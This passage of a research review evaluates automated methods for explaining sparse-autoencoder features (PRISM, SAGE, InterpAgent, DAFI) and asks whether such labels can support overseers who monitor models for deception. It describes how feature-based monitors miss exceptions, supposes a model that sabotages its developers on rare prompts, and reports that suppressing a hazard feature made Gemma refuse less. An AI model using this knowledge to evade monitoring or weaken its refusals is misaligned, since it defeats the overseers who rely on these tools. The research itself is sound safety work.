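A label that fits both features equally well gets about 0.5, as guessing would.

In this invented example, feature A is active when people hide things from the authorities. Its only close neighbour, feature B, is active when they hide things from family or friends. The table compares two possible labels for feature A. Each cell gives the scorer's probability for the A text and then for the B text.

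| Text that activates only A | Text that activates only B | "People keeping secrets" | "Hiding evidence from the authorities" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She shredded the invoices before the audit. | They hid the cake until Dana arrived. | 0.90, 0.93 (wrong) | 0.97, 0.04 (right) |
| He gave the detective a false name. | She kept the diagnosis from her brother. | 0.84, 0.95 (wrong) | 0.88, 0.10 (right) |
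| The firm kept a second set of accounts. | He never told his parents about the wedding. | 0.92, 0.90 (right) | 0.91, 0.07 (right) |
| The witness said she had seen nothing. | The twins never said who broke the vase. | 0.86, 0.81 (right) | 0.40, 0.45 (wrong) |

The vague label has a discrimination score of 2/4, or 0.50, and the specific one has 3/4, or 0.75. Suppose the tester also computes a detection score from the four A texts and four unrelated sentences about the weather, counting any probability above 0.5 as "active". If the scorer rejects all the weather sentences, the vague label gets 8 out of 8, while the specific label gets 7 because the scorer misses the text about the witness. The vague label therefore gets the higher detection score, even though an overseer couldn't use it to tell whether the model is concealing a crime or something harmless, like a cake.

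McCann hasn't yet tried the discrimination score on real labels. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, it would also take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. But better descriptions can reduce this problem. In their notes, the experts distinguished some of the "plural nouns" features, for instance as active in algebra or in scientific text, but the short labels left those details out.

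### Several patterns in one feature

The usual method asks the explainer what a feature's activating texts have in common, which assumes that they share something. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. Its method, PRISM, collects about 1,000 texts on which a feature or neuron is highly active and sorts them into five groups by meaning. A language model then describes each group separately. The feature probably has one meaning if the five descriptions are similar, and is probably polysemantic (has several meanings) if they differ widely.

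A single label can hide a neuron's other meanings. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having one meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of the texts that activate it included quantities, indefinite articles and opinions. For an SAE feature from Gemma Scope, however, all five descriptions were about time, which shows that asking for five descriptions doesn't force the explainer to invent five meanings.

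To test each description, the researchers had a language model write ten texts that fit it. The description's score is the probability that one of these texts activates the feature more strongly than a random text does.

| What the method described | Earlier method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
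| SAE features in GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| SAE features in Gemma 2 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

PRISM's best description was much better than the earlier method's for neurons, but no better for SAE features. The comparison also favours PRISM, since choosing the best of five attempts would raise the score even if the attempts were no better on average. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons are easier to interpret reliably than SAE features. These scores alone don't establish this, because the formula counts a tie as a failure. SAE features are zero on most texts, so ties may be common and guessing may not score 0.5.

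A small test with people supports PRISM's measure of polysemanticity. Seven participants described the groups of texts belonging to eight features and rated how well the descriptions fitted together. Their ratings generally agreed with PRISM's, which shows that PRISM measures variety much as people perceive it. The test does not show that five descriptions help people more than one.

### The case against one meaning per feature

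PRISM's results suggest that many neurons have more than one meaning, but that SAE features can often be treated as having one, at least judging by the text that activates them. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2026) similarly found that features typically responded to only one of several known concepts, such as sentiment and tense. But each concept was spread over many features, and steering one feature often affected several concepts.

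An overseer who searches for "the deception feature" assumes that the feature has one meaning, that no other feature shares that meaning, and that it has only one effect. The first assumption could be true even if the other two are false. The many features with deception labels in Llama might each respond to a part of the concept, in which case suppressing one would leave the others in place. Steering could also change something other than honesty, as when the feature for articles and linking words made the model apologise.

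The assumption is practical as a first guess because a single short label is quick to write, easy to search, and roughly correct for a feature like the one about time. Treating that label as the feature's definition is risky, though. An explainer that has to give one answer can't report that the texts have nothing in common, so its label will look much the same whether the feature has one meaning or five.

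### Explainable features in untrained models

A good label might still describe something trivial. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 features from each SAE, then calculated fuzzing scores for the labels.

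In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one. The difference between trained and random versions was clearer in the smallest models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell close to chance.

The likely reason is that a random network still processes a given word similarly each time. The word "and" produces a characteristic pattern of numbers, so an SAE can learn a feature for it, and the label "the word 'and'" will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features from random models were mostly active on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts.

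Features from a random network can score as well as those from a trained model, even though a random network has no goals and can't deceive anyone. A high average score is therefore no evidence that features reflect anything a model has learned, though features from trained models may still be meaningful. Researchers who report scores for safety features should also report them for a random model, and check whether the features respond to more than particular words.

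Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, and in another they let the directions move only slightly from a random start. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing facts inside the model.

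That comparison needs care because the altered SAEs could still learn a lot. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful direction at right angles to that starting point. A feature that reliably predicts and controls a behaviour is also useful to an overseer, whatever its origin. The result counts mainly against the claim that high scores prove an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

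In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested that claim directly. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The test was probably harder than a real model would be, because about 20 active features were crowded into 100 dimensions, but it is another reason to expect SAEs to miss rare and dangerous concepts.

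### Which of these problems better explanations could fix

A better explainer could help most with collisions and polysemantic features. It could compare a feature with its neighbours before describing it, and list several patterns when a feature has them. Both changes require more computation but not a different SAE.

For absorption and low sensitivity, a better explanation could make the label more accurate without making the feature more useful. An explainer that tested many words might correct "starts with S" to "starts with S, except 'short' and some others". That label would predict the feature better, and an overseer who read it would know not to rely on the feature alone. But a monitor built on the feature would still miss every exception. To catch them, the overseer would need additional features, a probe or a better SAE. Automated tests will also tend to give the corrected label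 a higher score, so a rising score doesn't show that the monitor has improved.

No explanation can help with a feature that is an accident of training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained several SAEs on the same model from different random starting points and ranked features by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 highest-ranked features had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

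They traced this to a few extremely large activations, which put up to 99.9% of the variation in some models along a single direction. Many different combinations of features can reproduce that direction equally well, so each SAE learns its own. Removing one of these features upsets the balance between them and does a lot of damage, which makes the feature look important. An explainer might find a plausible label for such a feature, even though a second training run could produce an SAE without it.

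In this case the remedy was to change the SAE. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match in another run. Gemma 2 models hardly had the problem even without this change. Across whole dictionaries, though, only 44–68% of features had a match even after the change. It is therefore worth checking that a safety feature reappears in a second SAE before putting much effort into explaining it.

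## Multi-Shot AutoInterp and the claim that opaque features can be explained

Other features may look opaque only because the explainer had a single attempt at them. In *Multi-Shot AutoInterp*, a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde (2026) let language models experiment on a feature before settling on an explanation. These explanations predicted activations better than existing methods, and some made sense of features that the researchers had at first found opaque. The researchers conclude that they had underestimated how many features people could eventually understand, and that the additional features may include some that matter for safety. That conclusion depends on several steps, and there is evidence for only the first two.

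### Several attempts instead of one

Maher and colleagues start from the worry that interpretability research may have fundamental limits if some features are beyond human grasp. But they noticed that earlier studies usually asked for an explanation without letting the explainer, human or model, run any tests. Failure to explain a feature without tests is weak evidence that it is incomprehensible. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, understood their code error feature only after several tests.

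Multi-Shot AutoInterp gives a language-model agent the same freedom. The agent works in a loop:

1. It forms a hypothesis about what activates the feature.
2. It tests the hypothesis on new sequences of text chosen for that purpose.
3. It receives the feature's activations on those sequences.
4. It revises the explanation and begins again.

One of the features that the researchers came to understand this way is active on tokens that represent conceptual parallelism. An invented example shows why a feature like this might need several rounds. Suppose its most activating texts include "Oars move a boat as wings move a bird" and "What flour is to a baker, clay is to a potter". A one-pass explainer might reasonably write "comparisons" and stop. An agent could go on to try these sentences:

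| Hypothesis | New sentence | Prediction | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | This road is longer than that bridge. | active | 0 |
| Clauses with matching grammar | The kettle boiled and the parcel arrived. | active | 0.3 |
| An idea that mirrors an earlier one | Cities have mayors. A ship, likewise, needs its captain. | active | 6.8 |
| An idea that mirrors an earlier one | A ship needs its captain, and the captain needs sleep. | inactive | 0 |

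All three hypotheses fit the two original texts, so an explainer given only those texts couldn't have identified the right one, but the new sentences make it possible to tell the hypotheses apart.

An agent can also misuse this freedom by adding an exception every time a prediction fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a way to judge such additions. They distinguish an explanation's *accuracy*, which is how well it fits the data its author already had, from its *fruitfulness*, which is how well it fits data the author hadn't seen:

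$$\mathrm{Acc}(E) = P(x_T \mid E) \qquad \mathrm{Fruit}(E) = P(x_I \mid E)$$

Here $x_T$ is the data used to build explanation $E$, and $x_I$ is the later data. They call an explanation *hard to vary* if no small edit to it would increase

$$\log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ measures the explanation's complexity. Suppose a hypothesis gave one surprising activation a probability of 1/8. An exception that fully accounts for it gains 3 bits of accuracy (using logarithms to base 2). If the exception takes 20 bits to state, it isn't worth adding. Ten independent surprises of the same kind would gain 30 bits and justify it. Every sentence the agent tries becomes part of $x_T$, so a fair score needs texts that the agent never saw.

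More rounds won't help with every kind of opaque feature, because the agent's only feedback is the feature's activations. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026), which introduces a later iterative system, classes Multi-Shot AutoInterp among the methods that study a feature's input and not its effects. An output-centric feature, such as the Pythia feature that promotes female pronouns, could remain opaque however many sentences the agent tries.

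### What a gain of 7.7% could mean

For difficult SAE features, Maher and colleagues report "7.7% greater prediction accuracy" than current methods. They don't state in their abstract whether this gain is relative or in percentage points. Suppose a scorer with a one-pass explanation classifies 130 of 200 texts correctly, or 65%. A relative gain of 7.7% would raise that to 70%, or 140 texts, while a gain of 7.7 points would raise it to 72.7%, or about 145. The difference matters little to the argument, because the scorer would still get more than a quarter of the texts wrong in both cases.

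How the gain is spread over the features matters more. With 50 features, an average gain of 7.7 points could come from ten features that each gained 38.5 points while the rest stayed the same. The agents would then have made real progress on a fifth of the features that one-pass explainers had failed to explain. But the same average could come from every feature gaining 7.7 points. The agents might then have slightly improved many descriptions without making any opaque feature clear. Only the first result would be a good reason to raise an estimate of how many features people can understand.

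The choice of "difficult" features could also create a gain on its own. The abstract doesn't explain how the researchers chose them, but an obvious way is to take features whose one-pass explanations scored badly. Some of those features would have scored badly by chance, and would do better on a second attempt of any kind. This effect could be large, given the stability of only 0.18 that van der Ben and colleagues measured for detection scores on one model under fresh draws. If the average score is 0.70 and a feature scored 0.55, its expected score on a new draw is

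$$0.70 + 0.18 \times (0.55 - 0.70) \approx 0.67$$

That is an apparent gain of 12 points with no improvement in the method. Researchers can avoid this by writing new one-pass explanations for the chosen features, then scoring both kinds of explanation on the same new texts. The texts have to be the same because even average scores can change with the source of the text. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the mean simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four bodies of text, a bigger difference than the 12-point gain, though the mean detection score ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688.

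Another control would separate the effect of experimenting from the effect of having more attempts. An agent that revises its explanation five times gets five chances to write a good one, so a one-pass explainer could write five independent explanations and keep the one that does best on a separate set of texts. If the agent still did better, the improvement would be due to its experiments, as Maher and colleagues' hypothesis requires. There is some reason to doubt that it would do better, because *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that another agent that could test hypotheses and steer the model only matched one-pass scores.

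A set of difficult features may also contain many that don't represent anything the model has learned in a stable way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares SAE features that reappear when training starts from a different random point with features that don't. The stable ones had noticeably higher detection scores. Among explanations that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features but only 11.3% of those for stable ones, which suggests that many unstable features respond to fragments of words. An agent might well find that a puzzling feature fires on a particular run of letters. That explanation would raise the score and a person could understand it, but they would learn little from it about how the model thinks.

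### Shared, machine-only and alien concepts

Kola Ayonrinde had already set out the philosophical question behind this work with Louis Jaburi. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider the set of concepts available to a machine, $C_M$, and the set that people understand, $C_H$. Comparing the two gives three kinds of concept:

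- **Shared concepts**, $C_M \cap C_H$, are available to both.
- **Machine-only concepts**, $C_M \setminus C_H$, are available to the machine but not yet to people. People may be able to learn some of them through effort, translation or a good explanation.
- **Alien concepts**, $C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$, are the machine-only concepts that play a causal role in the machine's computation but that people could never come to understand.

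The *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that alien concepts are rare or unimportant. In its strong form, people can understand *everything* important to the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class", and in its weak form they can understand *most* of it. The principle applies when people have plenty of time, concise explanations, and aids to memory and thought.

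Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments that the principle is true, but they argue that it matters. If most of a model's concepts were incomprehensible, researchers could not explain the model to anyone, so a convincing case against even the weak form should lead researchers to reconsider what they work on. If the principle is true, people could learn whatever machines discover, instead of living in a world built on knowledge that no person has.

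Their broader view of neural networks gives some grounds for optimism. A network that performs well on new data must have picked up regularities in its training data. Regularities allow a shorter description, and finding one is often part of understanding something. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a shorter description isn't enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand. They also accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case there may be no interesting general explanation to find.

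### Problems with the principle

They suggest that a proof might come from an analogy with computers, which they compare to the physicist David Deutsch's views on explanation. Any Turing machine, an idealised computer, can simulate any other, and perhaps any intelligence of a certain kind can likewise explain any other of that kind. But simulating something is different from understanding it. A person with enough paper and time could calculate every activation in a language model by hand and still not know why it refused a request. An overseer also has limited time, so an explanation that takes a lifetime to absorb would be of little use even if it satisfied the principle.

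A bigger difficulty is that nobody has defined the explanatory complexity class. If someone found a concept that no person could understand, a defender of the strong form could reply that the machine must belong to a different class. Without a definition, no observation could count against the strong form, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations of neural networks to be falsifiable. They ask other researchers to supply a definition and then a proof.

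The weak form is easier to believe but less useful for safety. They suggest that "most" could mean most of the variance in a network's behaviour. If a model behaves normally on nearly every prompt and sabotages its developers on one in a million, normal behaviour would account for almost all of that variance, and people could understand 99.9% of it without understanding the sabotage.

The principle may also matter less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim. They acknowledge that the explanation someone needs depends on the purpose, and that a rough one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. A probe can flag likely deception even if no one can describe every concept it relies on. If the principle is false, researchers would lose the prospect of a full explanation, but they could still look for rough explanations and useful warning signs.

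Evidence about features can't easily show whether an opaque feature represents an alien concept or a shared one that nobody has explained yet, because failed attempts to explain it look the same in both cases. The feature may also not be one of the model's concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses an SAE assumes that concepts are directions and that few are present at once. Where those assumptions are wrong, the SAE may split a simple concept into pieces that make no sense.

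### From a better score to a safer model

Maher and colleagues' improvement in prediction is evidence that the new explanations contain more information about when a feature is active, but a person might not be able to use that information. An agent could write a page of conditions and exceptions that a scorer can apply easily but a reader can't keep in mind. The scorer and the model under study may also share concepts that people lack. If a feature represents one of these concepts, a vague hint might be enough for the scorer to recognise it and predict well, so the explanation could get a high score even though a person would learn nothing from it.

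The researchers found some explanations insightful, which is better evidence of human understanding because they had been unable to make sense of those features before. The parallelism example supports the claim that a feature can look opaque and still have a meaning people can grasp. But parallelism is a shared concept that writers and teachers discussed long before language models existed, and the agent's contribution was to connect it with an unexplained feature. So the example can't show that iteration would help people understand a concept they don't already have, and it has little bearing on whether alien concepts exist. Maher and colleagues go further and suggest that people might learn new scientific concepts from AI in this way, but this is conjecture.

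A feeling of insight can also mislead. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research groups that explained how the same model performs the same algorithmic task. Both explanations looked valid, but the proposed mechanisms contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation to give a continuous chain of causes. "Active on conceptual parallelism" is a testable description of when a feature fires, but it leaves out what the feature then does.

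To establish that the feature *represents* parallelism, researchers would need to show that three conditions hold, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take from Jacqueline Harding: the activation carries information about parallelism, the model uses that information, and the activation can be made to misrepresent. Researchers could test the last condition by swapping in the activation from a sentence with a parallel, as Huang and colleagues did with years. Experiments on new sequences test only whether the activation carries information about parallelism.

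People outside the research team might not understand these explanations. The researchers had studied the features and knew what had puzzled them, so a short phrase could remind them of a lot that a new reader wouldn't know. To test this, researchers could give some people the iterative explanation and others the one-pass explanation, then ask both groups to predict the feature's activations on new texts. Maher and colleagues mention no such test in their abstract. Even readers who predicted well might have learned about several features that share a label, as McCann warns.

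The last step, to safety-relevant features, is also conjecture. Conceptual parallelism has no obvious connection with danger, and a correct explanation of a more relevant feature may still not be useful. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in models trained to act in a strategic environment with several agents, individual features were often neither interesting nor actionable, even when correctly explained. The researchers had a language model rate how much each feature would help them understand the agents' behaviour, discarded those rated below 3 out of 5, and grouped the rest by the contexts and behaviour they reflected. The groups could reveal patterns that single features didn't.

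The "provocative" feature that Dupre la Tour and Mossing found would be a harder test of the claim about safety than parallelism is. An agent that experimented only with new texts might describe very well which political arguments activate the feature, and raise its prediction score, without discovering that the feature can make the model misbehave.

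## How iterative explainers work, from SAGE to DAFI

Multi-Shot AutoInterp is one of several systems in which a language model experiments on a feature before settling on an explanation. Most try new texts and record when the feature is active. DAFI, the newest, also steers the feature and records which words become more likely, so it may detect a feature that looks harmless from its activating texts but changes what the model says.

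The approach began in 2024 with MAIA, an agent that Rott Shaham and colleagues built to study the inside of vision models. MAIA designs experiments using tools that generate images and find the ones that most activate a neuron, then revises its explanation based on the results. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar agent for SAE features in language models.

### SAGE and the "can't" feature

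Feature 24625 in Qwen3 4B, a small open model, shows how SAGE works. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their automated labels, describes the feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE would examine it in these steps, with GPT-5 doing the writing and judging:

1. It takes the ten texts that activate the feature most and writes four hypotheses. Its instructions ask for specific claims, at least one of them about what should *not* activate the feature. Here, the hypotheses might be that the feature responds to every "n't", only to "can't", or to negation in general, and that it ignores "cannot".
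2. For each hypothesis, it writes a sentence that should activate the feature strongly if the hypothesis is right. If every "n't" counts, then a sentence with "won't" should work.
3. It runs the sentence through the model and reads off the feature's activation. In the real tests, "won't" and "don't" both gave zero.
4. It decides what to do with the hypothesis. It accepts one whose sentence activated the feature as predicted, refines one that was partly right, and rejects one that keeps failing. When a result contradicts a hypothesis, it can also keep the hypothesis for the moment and try another sentence to find out why.
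5. It reviews the evidence up to three times, orders more tests where there are gaps, and combines the accepted hypotheses into a final explanation. If several unrelated hypotheses survive, the feature is probably polysemantic and the explanation covers them all.

SAGE's explanation was that the feature detects the end of "can't" and no other contraction. Neuronpedia had linked another feature, from Gemma, to locks in multithreaded code, which stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE found that this feature was active on such locks in several programming languages but not on "He turned the lock on the door." An overseer would similarly want to know whether a feature labelled "attack" responds to chess.

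Han and colleagues compared SAGE's explanations with one-pass explanations that GPT-5 wrote from the same texts, using two measures. For *generative accuracy*, a language model writes sentences from the explanation alone, and the score is the share of those sentences that activate the feature to at least half its highest known level. *Predictive accuracy* is the simulation score from OpenAI's original method, calculated on new texts with high, medium and low activations. The table averages the published results over four layers of each model.

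| Model | Generative, one-pass | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-pass | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The large gains are all in generative accuracy, and there is reason to discount them. SAGE's whole loop consists of writing sentences from a hypothesis and checking whether they activate the feature, which is also how generative accuracy is measured. The measure also favours narrow explanations. If a feature responded to every "n't" but the explanation mentioned only "can't", sentences with "can't" would all activate the feature and the explanation would get a perfect score. Predictive accuracy is the fairer test, and the average gain on it is about 0.07.

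Han and colleagues call generative accuracy a measure of causal validity, but it concerns only what activates the feature. SAGE never tests what effects the feature has.

The sample was ten random features per layer, 120 in total, and no people rated the results. Some of the explanations would be hard for most readers to understand. One begins "Expository-definition scaffolding (endowed-with PPs and predicate coordination", where "PPs" means prepositional phrases. GPT-5 may be able to predict activations from that, but an overseer with no training in linguistics probably couldn't.

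### Tests that a wrong explanation should fail

SAGE can accept a wrong hypothesis if it picks an easy test. For example, it might test "responds to every n't" with a sentence that contains "can't".

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) makes the test harder by replacing random non-activating text with *near misses*, sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. Suppose the invented concealment feature from the first section is wrongly labelled "audits and police investigations". The three sentences that activate it most are about shredded invoices, a lie to a detective and wiped logs. If the three non-activating sentences are about rain, flour and football, a scorer using this label gets all six right. If they are the near misses about auditors asking for invoices, a detective finishing his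 coffee and a broker's perjury conviction, the scorer is likely to get all three wrong, which would lower its accuracy to 50%.

Ma and colleagues report that testing with near misses exposed biases in existing methods, whose explanations tend to be too broad. McCann's discrimination score is similar, but its hard cases come from texts that activate a neighbouring feature.

They also changed the form of the explanation and how the explainer searches for it. An explanation consists of separate components instead of one phrase, which should suit a polysemantic feature, since each pattern can have its own component. The explainer searches a tree in which each explanation can have several competing revisions. It can abandon a branch and return to an earlier version, whereas an explainer that keeps revising one explanation can be stuck with the effects of a bad revision. Both changes improved explanation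 quality in their tests.

In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) later tested features that supposedly represent reasoning. They inserted tokens into other texts and had a language model help construct counterexamples. Inserting tokens could reveal, for example, that a "reasoning" feature responds only to the word "therefore". The same test would be worth running on any feature for deception.

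### Finding safety features before explaining them

SAGE needs someone to choose a feature first. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, May 2026) describes InterpAgent, which can instead start from a request such as "find safety-relevant features". A supervising model passes the request to one agent that finds candidate features and another that explains them.

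The finding agent runs groups of prompts through the model, such as harmful prompts and others, and records every feature's activation on each prompt. It then uses a statistical test to check whether each feature's activations are higher in one group. Because it tests thousands of features, many would pass by chance, so it corrects for the number of tests. It also drops features whose activations differ reliably but only very slightly between groups. A language model then discards candidates that don't seem specific or relevant. In a trial on languages, this last filter kept only 6 of 3,394 candidates for Arabic and Hebrew, and 30 of 753 for English, German and Dutch.

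In the safety trial, the agent searched three layers of Gemma 2 2B with harmful prompts and ended up with four features. There were none in layer 0, one in layer 8 and three in layer 11. The search for coding and maths features showed the opposite pattern, with most in layer 0 and none in layer 11. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando take this as a sign that deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, though four features are too few to be strong evidence.

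The harmful-content features were clearly more active on harmful prompts than on random ones, so their topics are relevant to safety. But this comparison can't show whether the features respond to harm or only to the subject, because a feature for weapons vocabulary could produce the same result. Harmless prompts on the same subjects, such as questions about the history of gunpowder, would have tested this.

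One further experiment tested a causal effect. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando asked for a feature related to a particular kind of hazardous content, and the agent searched with a small set of sensitive prompts and matched harmless ones. They then strongly lowered the top candidate in the chat version of Gemma. The model became less likely to refuse a sensitive request on that subject. It still answered ordinary questions normally and still refused an unrelated illicit request, so the steering hadn't simply damaged the model. (They withheld the feature's number and the details of the intervention.)

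In this case, lowering a feature for dangerous content made the model less safe. Templeton and colleagues had found something similar in Claude 3 Sonnet, where a general harm feature contributed most to a refusal. An overseer who suppressed a feature as a precaution because its label described a hazard could be switching off a safeguard. The demonstration used a handful of prompts and steered the feature far outside its natural range. Steering with random features at the same strength would have been a useful further control.

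The agent's search method can also miss important features. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried it on the neurons of a small model trained so that most of its connections are zero. Other researchers had spent about a day identifying four neurons that this model uses to close quotation marks in Python code. The agent found two of the four in under two minutes. It missed one of the others because that neuron is active on both single and double quotation marks, so its activity did not differ between the groups of prompts. The agent would miss a safety feature that is equally active on harmful and harmless prompts for the same reason.

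### Did refinement help InterpAgent's explanations?

The explaining agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then scores its explanation on seven measures, including detection and fuzzing. It revises the explanation up to four times. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report how often a revised version ranked above the one-pass explanation.

| Model that wrote the explanations | Features | One-pass version ranked first | A revised version ranked first |
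|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

They conclude that refinement consistently beats the one-pass baseline. But each comparison included four revised explanations and only one from a single pass. If all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised version would come first 80% of the time. Revised versions came first almost exactly that often for Gemini and Claude, and less often for GPT-4o mini. The revised versions often resemble one another, so their scores probably rise and fall together, and the fair benchmark lies somewhere between 50% and 80%. Even so, the table is weak evidence that refinement helped. A better test would compare the one-pass explanation with only the final revision, on new texts.

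One of their case studies shows how noisy the ranking can be. A feature's one-pass label was about knowledge and troubleshooting, and the agent improved on this by discovering that the feature responds to informal French. Two of the revised explanations had nearly the same wording, both describing informal French in discussions of technology. For one, the prompts meant to activate the feature did so 2.5 standard deviations more strongly than the controls. For the other, they activated it 0.7 standard deviations less strongly than the controls. The agent writes new test prompts for each explanation, so much of the difference may come from the prompts.

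For another feature, the explanations "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" scored about equally well, and all four revisions scored worse. The agent flagged the feature as polysemantic and reported the competing explanations without choosing one.

### Describing what a feature promotes

*Output-centric explanation* starts from what a feature does to the model's output. VocabProj, the method that needs the least computation, is the calculation EleutherAI used to find that a Pythia feature promotes female pronouns. But it ignores everything the later layers do. Liu and colleagues note that in early layers it often just returns words like those that activate the feature.

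Token Change, a method from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025), raises a feature's activation while the model runs and records which tokens become more probable, so it measures the feature's actual effect on the output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that combining descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs gave a more faithful description of the feature.

DAFI, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the two descriptions separate and adds a third that connects them. In their example, a feature is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". The labels "cats" and "cute things" each describe half of it. DAFI's explanation would be that the feature responds to cats and pushes the model toward affectionate language.

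Each part has its own score. For the input description, a language model writes prompts that fit the description and *boundary prompts* that are close to it but outside it. $\mathrm{Act}$ is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature, and $\mathrm{Bnd}$ is the share of boundary prompts that don't. The input score is their harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{Act} \cdot \mathrm{Bnd}}{\mathrm{Act} + \mathrm{Bnd}}$$

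Suppose 9 of 10 fitting prompts activate the feature and 7 of 10 boundary prompts leave it inactive. The score is then

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.7}{0.9 + 0.7} = \frac{1.26}{1.6} = 0.7875$$

An ordinary average would give 0.80. The average and the harmonic mean differ more when one share is very low. With $\mathrm{Act}$ at 1 and $\mathrm{Bnd}$ at 0.2, the average is 0.60 but the harmonic mean is 0.33. DAFI also requires both shares to reach 0.8, so the description in the example fails because its boundary share is too low.

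The boundary prompts fix the main weakness of SAGE's generative accuracy. Suppose a feature responds to every "n't", but its explanation mentions only "can't". The explanation would have a perfect $\mathrm{Act}$, but a boundary prompt with "won't" would also activate the feature and lower $\mathrm{Bnd}$.

For the output description, DAFI raises the feature in texts where it is already active, usually at the token where it is strongest. It keeps up to 30 tokens whose scores rose the most and up to 30 whose scores fell the most. Let $\Delta(v)$ be the change for token $v$, and let $a_v$ be 1 if a language model judges that the description covers $v$ and 0 if not. With $T^+$ for the promoted tokens and $T^-$ for the suppressed ones, the output score is

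$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{v \in T^+} a_v\,\Delta(v) \;-\; \sum_{v \in T^-} a_v\,|\Delta(v)|}{\sum_{v \in T^+} \Delta(v)}$$

In an invented example, the feature raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "litter" by 1, and lowers "fierce" by 1.5. The description "affectionate words" covers 5 of the 6 points gained, so it scores 0.83. "Words for describing animals" covers the same 5 points but loses 1.5 for including "fierce", which the feature lowers, so it scores (5 − 1.5)/6, or 0.58. Liu and colleagues added this penalty because descriptions broad enough to cover everything did well on an early version of the score.

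A language model scores the connection between input and output from 1 to 5, and 4 is a pass. The agent has up to ten rounds. After each one, it finds the part that failed, changes as little as possible, and repeats only the steps that depend on the change. At the end, it returns the best-scoring set of three descriptions.

DAFI can also gather its own activating texts by trying every token in the model's vocabulary, about 256,000, in a very short text. For one Gemma feature, the first scan found no activating tokens. When the agent put the word "Despite" in front and scanned again, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance". The feature had looked inactive only because the earlier texts lacked the right context. Scans this short would still miss features that need a longer context.

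### DAFI's results

Liu and colleagues tested DAFI on features of Gemma 2 2B. They compared it with SAGE on inputs and Token Change on outputs, and with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on all three parts.

| Method | Features | Input score | Output score | Connection (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 100 | 78.3% | not measured | not measured |
| Token Change | 100 | not measured | 27.8% | not measured |
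| Claude Code, no budget limit | 25 | 94.0% | 54.8% | 4.0 |
| DAFI | 100 | 91.4% | 66.7% | 4.0 |

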